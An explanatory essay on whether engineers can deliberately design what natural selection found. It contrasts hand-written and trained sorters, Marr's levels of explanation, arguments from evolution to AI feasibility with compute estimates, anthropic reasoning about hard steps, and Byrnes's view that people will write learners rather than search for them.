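# Can people deliberately design solutions to problems that evolution solved?

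## What it means to design a solution that evolution found

Natural selection produced eyes, wings, walking and general intelligence without anyone planning them. Engineers have since built machines with some of the same abilities, such as flight and face recognition. In some cases they worked out what a problem required and assembled a solution from parts they understood. Other times they set up an automatic process that produced a solution, and afterwards could not explain how the solution worked. Whether people can deliberately design what evolution found depends a good deal on which of these approaches counts as design.

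### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting shows the difference on a small scale. Insertion sort is a standard method for putting a list of whole numbers in order, and *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook series Software Foundations, implements it in two functions of a few lines each. One function adds a number to an ordered list by placing it before the first entry that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The other takes the first number off an unsorted list, sorts the rest in the same way and inserts the number into the result. Software Foundations defines a sorting program as correct if, for every list, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input, meaning that no number has been lost or added. The proof is by induction. An empty list is in order, and inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it in order, so lists of every length come out in order.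 The Pomona College copy of *Insertion sort* cautions that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one.

The alternative is to train a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. The last layer gives the answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. A training program then feeds in an example, measures how wrong the answer is, and computes for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, thousands or millions of times. People usually write this learning algorithm, but the algorithm,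 not a person, sets the weights that make up the learned model.

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) asked what it would take to trust the trained sorter if it passed every test but a single wrong output in use would kill many living beings. Any test set has a longest list and a largest number, and the tests give no direct evidence about inputs beyond those. Flint would want to take the network apart and work out what each piece does before relying on it. He granted that sorting is an easy case for the hand-written program, since people already know how to sort. His stakes are also arguably artificially high, because few real systems must be right every time, but people who need only modest reliability still have to ask what the tests missed.

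Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, ran something close to this thought experiment. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort lists of 16 different integers. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, but even those that sorted lists of this length perfectly had not all learned the same method. In one batch of 100 training runs, with numbers between 1 and 128, 26% of the networks used both of their attention layers (the parts that relate each item in the input to the others) and could also sort longer lists. The rest relied on one attention layer and failed on longer lists.

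The reason is the spacing of the numbers. If 16 numbers come from a range of 128, neighbours in the sorted list are on average 129/17, or about 7.6, apart. With 64 numbers the average gap is about 2, and with all 128 it is exactly 1. The one-layer method had trouble telling close neighbours apart, and it failed even on short lists of consecutive integers. Random testing would almost never reveal this. Gatmiry and colleagues put the expected frequency of a fully consecutive list of 32 numbers, drawn from a range of 256, at $10^{-39}$. The failure was specific to networks with one attention head per layer, and every network they trained with two heads handled longer lists. The experiment therefore shows that a network can get a perfect test score with a faulty method, but not that trained sorters in general have this fault.

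Hand-written code can hide faults too. In *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) tried to prove that Java's standard sorting routine was correct and found a bug that can make it crash. According to de Gouw and de Boer, billions of computers and phones used the underlying method, TimSort. Despite this wide use, the people maintaining it did not know about the bug until the proof failed. The researchers then worked out exactly when the crash occurs, wrote a repaired version and verified mechanically that this bug was gone. They could do this because the code was divided into parts that a person can reason about.

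### Search and design

Search means generating many candidates and keeping those that score well, with or without knowing why they work. Natural selection is a search. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more offspring become common. The score is reproductive success, and no step requires anybody to know why a variant helps. An evolved solution is a structure or procedure in an organism that natural selection shaped and that performs a task. Gradient descent also searches, over settings of the weights, but it is better informed because it calculates which small change will lower the error, while mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Some people take evolution's success as evidence that engineers can succeed too, and that argument depends partly on whether the engineers would be designing or searching.

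Designing a system means building it from parts whose contribution to the result the builder can explain in advance. Flint described design as a loop of construction and factorization. In construction, the builder puts materials together and finds out how they behave. In factorization, the builder rearranges the result into pieces that each have what he called a helpful story, an account that is both simple and accurate. For example, a programmer may write tangled code until it works, then split off the piece that finds the minimum of a function and describe it in one line. She can then use that piece without thinking about how it works. People can understand a car this way at every level, from the whole vehicle to the engine and its parts, whereas biologists have studied trees for centuries and are still working out how they function.

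On this account, search constructs solutions without factoring them into subsystems. Most arrangements that work are tangled, just as most valid computer programs would be a mess to read, and nothing in a process that scores only performance favors the tidy ones. Design and search differ here only in degree, since trees and bodies do have organs and other subsystems, and Flint suggested that the limited amount of information a genome can hold pushes natural selection some way towards decomposable forms. The sharper difference is that a designer starts with an explanation and uses it to choose a part, whereas search keeps a part because it scored well, and any explanation comes later.

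### Four ways to obtain a solution

People can read while shaking their heads because a reflex turns their eyes the opposite way at nearly the same speed. Suppose an engineer wants a moving robot's camera to keep its picture steady in the same way. She has four options.

She can design from principles, without looking at an animal. When the robot's head turns at speed $h$, the camera must turn at speed $-h$ relative to the head to keep a distant scene still in the picture. So she fits a gyroscope to measure $h$, a circuit to reverse the sign, and a motor to turn the camera.

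Or she can reverse engineer the reflex by studying it until she understands what problem it solves and how, well enough to build another system on the same principle. She would find that fluid-filled canals in the inner ear sense the head's rotation, that a short nerve pathway carries the signal to the eye muscles, and that the cerebellum adjusts the strength of the response when the image slips. Her machine would still contain a gyroscope and a motor, but it would also recalibrate itself, a feature she might not have thought of on her own.

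Copying means reproducing the system part by part without knowing why it works. The engineer measures the strengths of the nerve connections and builds electronic equivalents. The copy may work well until somebody puts a magnifying lens on the camera. The image then moves further for each turn of the head, so the copied strengths are wrong. Unless the copy happens to include the machinery for recalibration, its builder doesn't know which strengths to change.

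Finally, she can run a new search. In the simplest version, the camera turns at speed $wh$, where $w$ is a single adjustable weight, and the error is the square of the remaining image motion, $(wh + h)^2$. The slope of the error with respect to $w$ is $2h^2(w + 1)$. Starting from $w = 0$, with $h = 1$ and steps of 0.1 times the slope, gradient descent moves $w$ to −0.2, then −0.36, then about −0.49, and on towards −1, the value the geometry gives, although nobody put the geometry in. Anyone can read the solution from a single weight, but with a million weights and raw camera images as input, the same procedure might hold the picture just as steady without its builder being able to read how it does so.

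A reflex is comparatively easy to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, gave it as an example of a domain where the world is simple and people should be good at building models. They contrasted it with recognising objects, where most of what a system has to know comes from a complicated world and may have no short description.

### Most engineering is a mixture

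AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how hard it is to classify a real system as simply designed or learned. People gave it the rules of each game and wrote its look-ahead procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. "Search" here refers to what the program does during play, not to how the engineers arrived at the procedure. Gradient descent set the weights of the network that evaluates positions and proposes moves. AlphaZero therefore looks like a hybrid, with more design than its successor MuZero, which learned its own model of the rules.

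If a hand-written procedure is enough to make a system a hybrid of design and search, then OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is one too, because people designed the learning algorithm that trained it. So is nearly every learned model. One could accept this and say that only biological evolution is search at every level. Designers also search, since they try things out, and some standard components of neural networks became standard because they worked better than the alternatives. It is more useful to ask of each component whether somebody chose it for a reason they could state or whether it survived because the system scored better with it. It also matters when a designed component runs. AlphaZero's look-ahead runs at every move, while the learning algorithm behind OpenAI Five had finished running before a match began.

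A search can need a surprising amount of design. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) first trained a standard network on the intermediate steps of insertion sort as well as on the final answers. By step 4, the network's internal state already contained the sorted answer for 32 of 64 test lists, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on each list, so the network was evidently using a different method. They then built far more of the algorithm into the network's structure. Numbers sat in a chain and changed places only with their neighbours, and after each step every position had to take one of a few discrete states. Trained only on lists of 16, this version sorted lists of 64 and 128 without error. When they removed one extra training signal, about the state of the algorithm's inner loop, it failed even on lists of 16.

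### Three levels of explanation

To reverse engineer a system, you have to know what an explanation of it would contain. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard answer, which he introduced with the example of a supermarket cash register (Marr, 1982).

The top level, called the computational level, describes what a device computes and why. A cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles. Buying an item and returning it should come to zero. These conditions define addition, so anything that satisfies them is adding, however it works inside. The next level down is representation and algorithm, such as decimal digits and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware,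 which may be gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the machine on quite different hardware.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stressed that answering the "why" at the top level requires looking outside the mechanism, at the environment and the tasks it sets. In the gaze reflex, for example, the nerves alone don't explain why the eyes should turn at $-h$. The reason becomes clear when one considers that the head moves while the scene stays still. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) made the same point about birds, arguing that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, because the feathers make sense only in light of aerodynamics.

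Copying can succeed with knowledge of the hardware alone. Reverse engineering requires understanding the computational level, but leaves the builder some freedom in choosing the algorithm and hardware. A person can therefore solve a problem that evolution solved without finding evolution's solution. For example, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio wrote two algorithms for matching the images from two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception ruled out the earlier one as the brain's method.

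### Three standards of success

An attempt to equal an evolved solution can succeed in three respects, and they come apart often enough to need separate names.

A designed system meets the performance standard if it does the task as well as the evolved one. It meets the robustness standard if it keeps working in new conditions, such as longer lists for a sorter or a different lens for the camera. Evolved systems have limits too, so a fair test puts both systems through the same change. A designed system meets the explanation standard if its builders can say why it works.

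A system can meet the performance standard without meeting the explanation standard. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that the trained network has millions of weights. The builders understand the code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. They can also inspect every weight, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, they still could not say in 2019 how the network tells a cat from a dog.

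People disagree about what counts as an explanation. A workable test is whether it lets the builders predict what will happen when they change a part or the conditions. Many computer scientists now hold that understanding something means compressing it into a shorter description from which the details follow, but brevity alone is too weak a test. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) compares Kepler's laws with a stenographer's shorthand. Both compress a record of where the planets were, but people can learn something about how planets move only from the laws.

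This kind of explanation can come after a search has found a solution. Gatmiry and colleagues analyzed the networks they had trained to sort, identified the two methods, and found that they could choose which one a network learned. Raising the scale of the second layer's random starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013 led every run to the two-layer method, and most of the resulting networks handled longer lists. They then trained four-layer networks on the same task, but the mechanisms they had identified did not carry over neatly.

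## Evolution's success as evidence that engineers can succeed

Anyone trying to build something that already exists in nature knows that it can exist. Proponents of the evolutionary argument go further and infer that, because evolution produced intelligence, engineers probably can too. Hans Moravec, then a robotics researcher at Stanford, gave an early version in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He held that if something evolved, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult.

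Moravec reasoned that the same arithmetic applies to biology and technology. Suppose a device has 12 parts and each part could be any of 10 types. Trying every combination takes $10^{12}$ trials. Designing four subassemblies of three parts each, one after another, takes $4 \times 10^3$, or 4,000, plus some effort to plan how they fit together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible device, but it is feasible to find. Moravec thought that natural selection had worked in stages like these, from molecules to cells to organs to animals, and that engineers could do the same. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

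Moravec thought that engineers were held back by a lack of computing power. He assumed that the human optic nerve has a million fibres, that the eye processes ten images a second, and that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 operations a second on million-pixel images. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought that engineers could make computers faster by a factor of about a million within ten years.

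John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was unconvinced. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which responds to a closely related essay, he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. Moravec's figure is the computing power needed to run a visual system once the program exists. It doesn't include the work of finding the program, and evolution's record might be informative about that work.

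Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued that people can design complex things much faster than natural selection can. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he treated human thought and natural selection as two processes that hit small targets in a huge space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random, for example, will almost never make something that drives. Natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a new complex design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky found this unsurprising, since selection started by accident and human brains are the product of millions of years of selection.

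The comparison is fair for the kinds of program that people know how to write. Whether it extends to vision or general intelligence is much less clear, because the programmer may not know which hundred parts to write. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman acknowledged that people's advantage over evolution may vary from problem to problem. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern people, who have theory and foresight, but evolution has had larger populations and far more time. Shulman suggested treating evolution's success as an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. This is useful, but the bound can still exceed the resources people have.

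The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. "Defeaters" were disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He was cautious because every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and many reasonable-looking predictions had failed, but he still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

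Chalmers left open how people would create intelligence. He listed brain emulation (simulating a brain neuron by neuron), artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and doubted that direct programming would be the method that succeeded. So even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that people can design intelligence, because its conclusion would also be true if they copied a brain or found an intelligent system through search.

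### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two lines of thought that earlier writers had run together. They called one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed to produce it, then doing so must be "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
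4. If engineers face no extreme difficulty, they will probably succeed before too long.
5. Therefore people will have such a machine before long.

"Non-hard" means roughly that evolution would produce intelligence on most planets with life, without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom regarded the first premise as well established and were willing to grant the fourth. The third is about engineers' skill, and evolution's success is no evidence of that. Natural selection could have produced intelligence easily even if people were very bad at designing it. Support for the premise has to come from other evidence, such as the record of engineers' attempts to build other things that had already evolved.

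Someone who thinks programmers will soon solve even problems that are extremely difficult for natural selection doesn't need to appeal to evolution. The argument therefore helps only people who think engineers are good enough to match a search that needed no great luck, but not so good that the difficulty of the search is irrelevant. McCarthy's comments on Moravec give one reason to lean towards the optimistic end of that range. Evolution cannot produce every possible design, so engineers have options that natural selection never had.

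In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers rerun evolution on a computer, so the argument doesn't depend on their ingenuity. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes new candidates by varying and combining the ones that did well. The argument keeps the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that doing so was non-hard. It adds that people will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past. If these premises are true, people could produce human-level intelligence without understanding it.

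### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast such computers would have to be. They left out much of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, and the part of history that matters for AI may have begun with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. They counted neurons because scoring the candidates is usually the step in a genetic algorithm that takes the most computation, and scoring a brain plausibly means letting it develop, learn and think.

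Most animal neurons belong to insects. There are about $10^{19}$ insects, and a generous estimate is that each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, $10^5$, for a total of $10^{24}$. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running the neurons at $10^9$ times their natural speed.

The remaining input is the cost $c$ of simulating one neuron for one second of its life, in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take another 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. In the other direction, models that summarise whole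 groups of neurons could cut the simple model's cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to as little as one operation per neuron. The speed required is then

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c \text{ operations per second.}$$

With $c$ between 1 and $10^{10}$, this comes to between $10^{34}$ and $10^{44}$. Shulman and Bostrom published a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. Their upper figure matches their inputs, but their lower figure is 1,000 times too small. It would be right only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second.

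The error makes little difference to their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed $10^{16}$ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching the printed lower figure would take 100 years, and reaching the corrected one would take about 120.

Computing for AI has since grown much faster than that. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. The run took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in total. Multiplying the speeds above by the $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds in a year gives operations per year, which can be compared with this total.

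| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total for the simulated billion years | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons summarised | 1 | $3 \times 10^{41}$ | $6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Very simple neuron | $10^3$ | $3 \times 10^{44}$ | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | $1.2 \times 10^6$ | $4 \times 10^{47}$ | $8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Many compartments | about $10^{10}$ | $3 \times 10^{51}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |

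Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, developers would reach the table's lowest compute estimate in about 21 years and its highest in about 35. Continued growth at that rate is far from certain, because much of it has come from higher spending, not only from better chips.

The table shows how much computation a developer can afford, but not how close anyone is to human-level intelligence. Developers trained Grok 4 with a learning algorithm that people wrote, on material that people had largely produced, so the training run started with much that evolution had to build from nothing.

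Engineers also would not have to repeat evolution's waste. Natural selection did not aim at intelligence, which uses energy and slows maturation, and much of it went into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Engineers could avoid this waste and use gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude more efficient, but had no good way to choose between these numbers.

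This uncertainty outweighs everything else in the estimate. Even the row requiring the least compute still needs 6 billion times Grok 4's training compute if the saving is 5 orders of magnitude, while a saving of 25 orders would bring every row below Grok 4's total. Simulating bodies and surroundings would take more compute, and a sceptic could insist on a world as detailed as the one in which our ancestors lived. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment built to reward the wanted abilities would probably work better, but they doubted that the savings would be large enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeed.

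### Evolving eyes in a simulation

Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) tried selection in an artificial environment on a much smaller problem than general intelligence. In *What if eye...?*, they evolved eyes and behaviour together in a physics simulator. Each simulated animal was a point with a direction and a forward speed. Its genes specified the number of eyes, their position and field of view, the light receptors, the pupil and lens, and the size of the neural network that processed the images.

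The search ran in two loops. In the inner loop, a learning algorithm trained each animal's network from scratch, rewarding it for doing well at a visual task. In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm used the animals' scores to choose and vary the genes of the next generation. The genes did not include the network's weights, so no animal inherited what an earlier one had learned.

All populations began with a single one-receptor eye. Some animals had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. They first evolved many one-receptor eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eye, but most ended up with seven eyes of four receptors each. Other animals had to tell "food" from "poison", spheres that differed only in how the pattern on them was rotated. These animals evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with a grid of 15 by 15 receptors. The researchers ran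 each task five times with different random seeds.

They then fixed the number and position of the eyes in the food task and let only the pupil evolve. It shrank until the eye was almost a pinhole camera, which gives a sharp but dark image, and performance levelled off. At generation 30 the researchers let a light-bending element in front of the receptors evolve as well. Performance dropped at first because the new shapes were random. The shapes became slightly convex between generations 30 and 50 and then developed into proper lenses, while the pupils widened and let in more light. By generation 130 the animals could find the food reliably. The reward depended on finding food and included no term for focus or sharpness.

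So a search can find a lens even when nobody specifies one as the goal. But Tiwary and colleagues had provided a sheet of material that could take the shape of a lens, along with genes that directly controlled its shape and its power to bend light. In real animals, many genes contribute to each trait, and lenses may have begun as a gradual thickening of the fluid inside the eye. Tiwary and colleagues did not model that thickening or how an embryo grows an eye.

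The results are far from an animal's vision in other ways too. An eye evolved in the simulation had 225 receptors, while a honeybee's eyes have about 5,000. A honeybee also uses its vision to steer, control its speed and watch other bees, whereas each simulated population had one task. The seven-eyed animals resembled the Strepsiptera, an unusual group of insects, more than a typical insect. Tiwary and colleagues attributed this to their simulation lacking some advantages of compound eyes, such as the way the units pack together and the pooling of signals from neighbouring receptors. In a further experiment, larger networks improved performance only if the eyes also became sharper. That fits what has been observed in animals, where those with sharp eyes devote more of their nervous systems to vision, but the experiment gives little idea of what it would take to evolve a mind.

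### Observers only find themselves where evolution succeeded

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. For most traits, we can reasonably infer that a trait was not hard to evolve from the fact that it evolved. As Shulman pointed out, if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find bats and dolphins using it. The inference is less reliable for intelligence, because a planet where intelligence never evolved has no one to observe its absence. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only those who exist can observe it.

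Shulman and Bostrom described two extreme possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, which evolve on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, they evolve on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. In either case, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom explained the two leading answers with a story. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates 1,000, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

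According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which you have to specify (for example, all humans). Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. In the heads world, you are certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, while in the tails world the chance is 10 in 1,000. If you see that you are in one of those ten rooms, the probability of heads is therefore $1/(1 + 0.01)$, or 100/101.

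The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, because it means 100 times as many people. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails are then equally likely.

The two assumptions give very different results when applied to evolution. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether or not it was hard to evolve, so finding this on our own planet is not evidence either way.

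Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence gains a factor of $10^{1000}$ because it implies $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us. Even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more likely, the odds against it would still be $10^{976}$ to 1. But SIA doesn't favour intelligence being as easy to evolve as possible, because it counts only observers who see what we see, which is that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet and that there is no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, there would be fewer late civilisations like ours, and an older one might already have settled here. SIA therefore favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves fairly reliably, though perhaps slowly.

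An argument that overrides almost any evidence should make people suspicious. SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Some philosophers accept this, but those who don't must look for evidence in the details of evolutionary history.

### What octopuses and crows add

Some of the evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop similar features. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have similar bodies, although their distant ancestors looked very different. Observers will always find every step needed for their own intelligence somewhere in their ancestry, however hard those steps were. This selection effect does not guarantee that any of the steps happened twice, or in animals that are not their ancestors, so a step that did was probably not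 absurdly hard.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large brains and good memories, and make some use of tools. Moravec described a film in which an octopus tried for a long time to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, went back to its lair several times, and finally came out and pulled the cork. Crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, can also solve problems. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Birds seem to do their more advanced learning in parts of the forebrain that mammals lack, which suggests that the ability evolved separately.

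The intelligence of crows and octopuses makes it unlikely that the path from a worm's nervous system to theirs depended on extraordinary luck. But their brains may work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a program that beats people at chess can be useless for anything else. Amodio (2019) noted that similar trade-offs involving brain size and slow life histories may have shaped intelligence in birds and mammals, but that these do not explain intelligence in the octopus and its relatives. The octopus is therefore a more independent case of intelligence evolving, but a less certain guide to what a human mind requires.

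A lucky step may also have occurred before the lineages split. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, stressed that every convergence depends on some earlier condition. Organs for seeing may have evolved hundreds of times, but all animals with eyes inherited the opsin proteins their eyes use, along with a regulatory gene called PAX6, from a common ancestor. Similarly, the common ancestor of humans, crows and octopuses already had neurons. If neurons, or some obscure feature of that early nervous system, were extremely hard to evolve, all three lineages benefited from the same piece of luck.

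The existence of octopuses and crows doesn't show that evolving from their level of intelligence to ours is easy. No other species is at our level, but that is only weak evidence that reaching it is hard, because people have driven many species extinct and now occupy the niche that a rival tool-user would need.

### What the timing adds

The date when humans appeared is also evidence, and the physicist Brandon Carter used it to argue that intelligence is rare. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve on an Earth-like planet, and there is no particular reason for that time to be close to the roughly 5.5 billion years that the planet stays habitable. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect humans to have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligent life. His argument assumes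 a very broad range of initial guesses about the typical time, so other biological evidence could overturn it.

The same dates limit how many lucky steps there could have been. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. If $n$ hard steps must happen in order, each with a constant small chance per year, the probability of completing them by time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. Among planets that complete them within the habitable period $T$, the share that have done so by time $t$ is $(t/T)^n$. Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so $t/T$ is 0.8. For seven steps the share is $0.8^7$, or 21%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom quoted from the economist Robin Hanson. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 steps about two in ten billion. Our early arrival would therefore be very surprising if luck had helped at hundreds of points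 along the way.

The calculation limits the number of hard steps but barely constrains how hard each one was. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and whom we hear about only if he succeeds. In successful attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take an hour, because any slower attempt would have failed. A single hard step in our past could therefore have been nearly impossible.

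How much a hard step matters to engineers depends on when it occurred. Shulman observed that early hard steps, such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, have little bearing on AI, since engineers already have computers. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees separated, about six million years ago.

Nervous systems might arise quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't be developed into a human-level brain, and the first kind to appear might keep better kinds from getting started. Timing can't rule this out, because on the lucky planets where the first kind could be developed that far, the fossil record would look the same as if nothing unusual had happened. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could conceivably get stuck in a similar dead end, although people are better than natural selection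 at abandoning one approach and starting another.

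## The view that people should design the learner and not the solution

Engineers can write a learning algorithm and let it acquire the rest from data, instead of rerunning evolution or writing an intelligent system by hand. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks people will create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, in this way. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues against predicting how AGI will be made from a comparison that is common in writing on AI safety. When gradient descent trains a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one, which plays the game. Natural selection similarly edited the genome, and through it the brain. People who draw this comparison may conclude that gradient descent will one day produce a mind as natural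 selection did, with nobody understanding how it works.

Byrnes preferred a comparison in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for training and running the Pac-Man player. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained player. Engineers take evolution's place because they write the code.

He allowed that search would play a part, but he thought it unlikely that three things would all be true: an automated search finds the algorithm, the search does most of the design work, so people can't tell how the result works, and the result is intelligent on its own, without the search still running. He could accept any two of these together. For example, people might use a search to tune the settings of a learner whose principles they understand. Or the learning algorithm might keep running for as long as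 the system is in use, as it does in people, whose synapses (the connections between neurons) change whenever they learn.

### Which parts to search for and which to write

Byrnes argued that learning algorithms are a good way to get image classifiers but not other learning algorithms, because automated search suits programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. A computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, and the classifier has to contain countless details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. By contrast, learning algorithms often run for weeks on a supercomputer, and they are simple enough to write by hand because they rest on a few general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again and that things are often made of other things.

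Slow tests limit a search because it gains information only when it tests a candidate. Suppose it takes a month to test whether a candidate learner can build up a common-sense picture of the world. A search that tests one candidate at a time would get through 120 in ten years. If each test reveals only whether the new candidate beats the old one, the search gains 120 bits of information, which is enough to adjust some settings but hardly enough to invent a learning algorithm from nothing. Running a thousand tests in parallel would help, but it would take a thousand times as much computing power. Byrnes expected that programmers facing such slow tests would look at each result, form a hypothesis and change the code themselves.

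He also argued that a learner found by search would run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices (tables of numbers), so a network that needs to sort a list has to build its sorting method out of matrix multiplications. A programmer who knows the system needs to sort can write a few lines that use the chip's fast operations for comparing numbers. Byrnes thought the learner could be several orders of magnitude slower as a result. One commenter expected a slowdown of much less than a factor of ten if engineers chose a network suited to their hardware. Neither had measurements, and Byrnes agreed that somebody could investigate the question.

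Byrnes's historical evidence was that engineers have never built flapping machines by breeding them over many generations. The same commenter replied that machine learning is unlike other engineering because it already depends on enormous automated searches, and because its learned models have improved greatly with little change to the learning algorithms. Byrnes conceded that historical arguments have limits, but said that learning algorithms had also changed in important ways, such as through the invention of the transformer.

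### The Bitter Lesson

Another commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored a well-known essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods based on human knowledge in the long run. In chess, a program that searched deeply through possible moves beat programs with built-in knowledge of the game. In Go, years of work on avoiding search proved useless once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Speech recognition moved from hand-coded facts about words and the vocal tract to statistics and then to deep learning, and computer vision changed similarly after 2012. In each case, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held the programs back.

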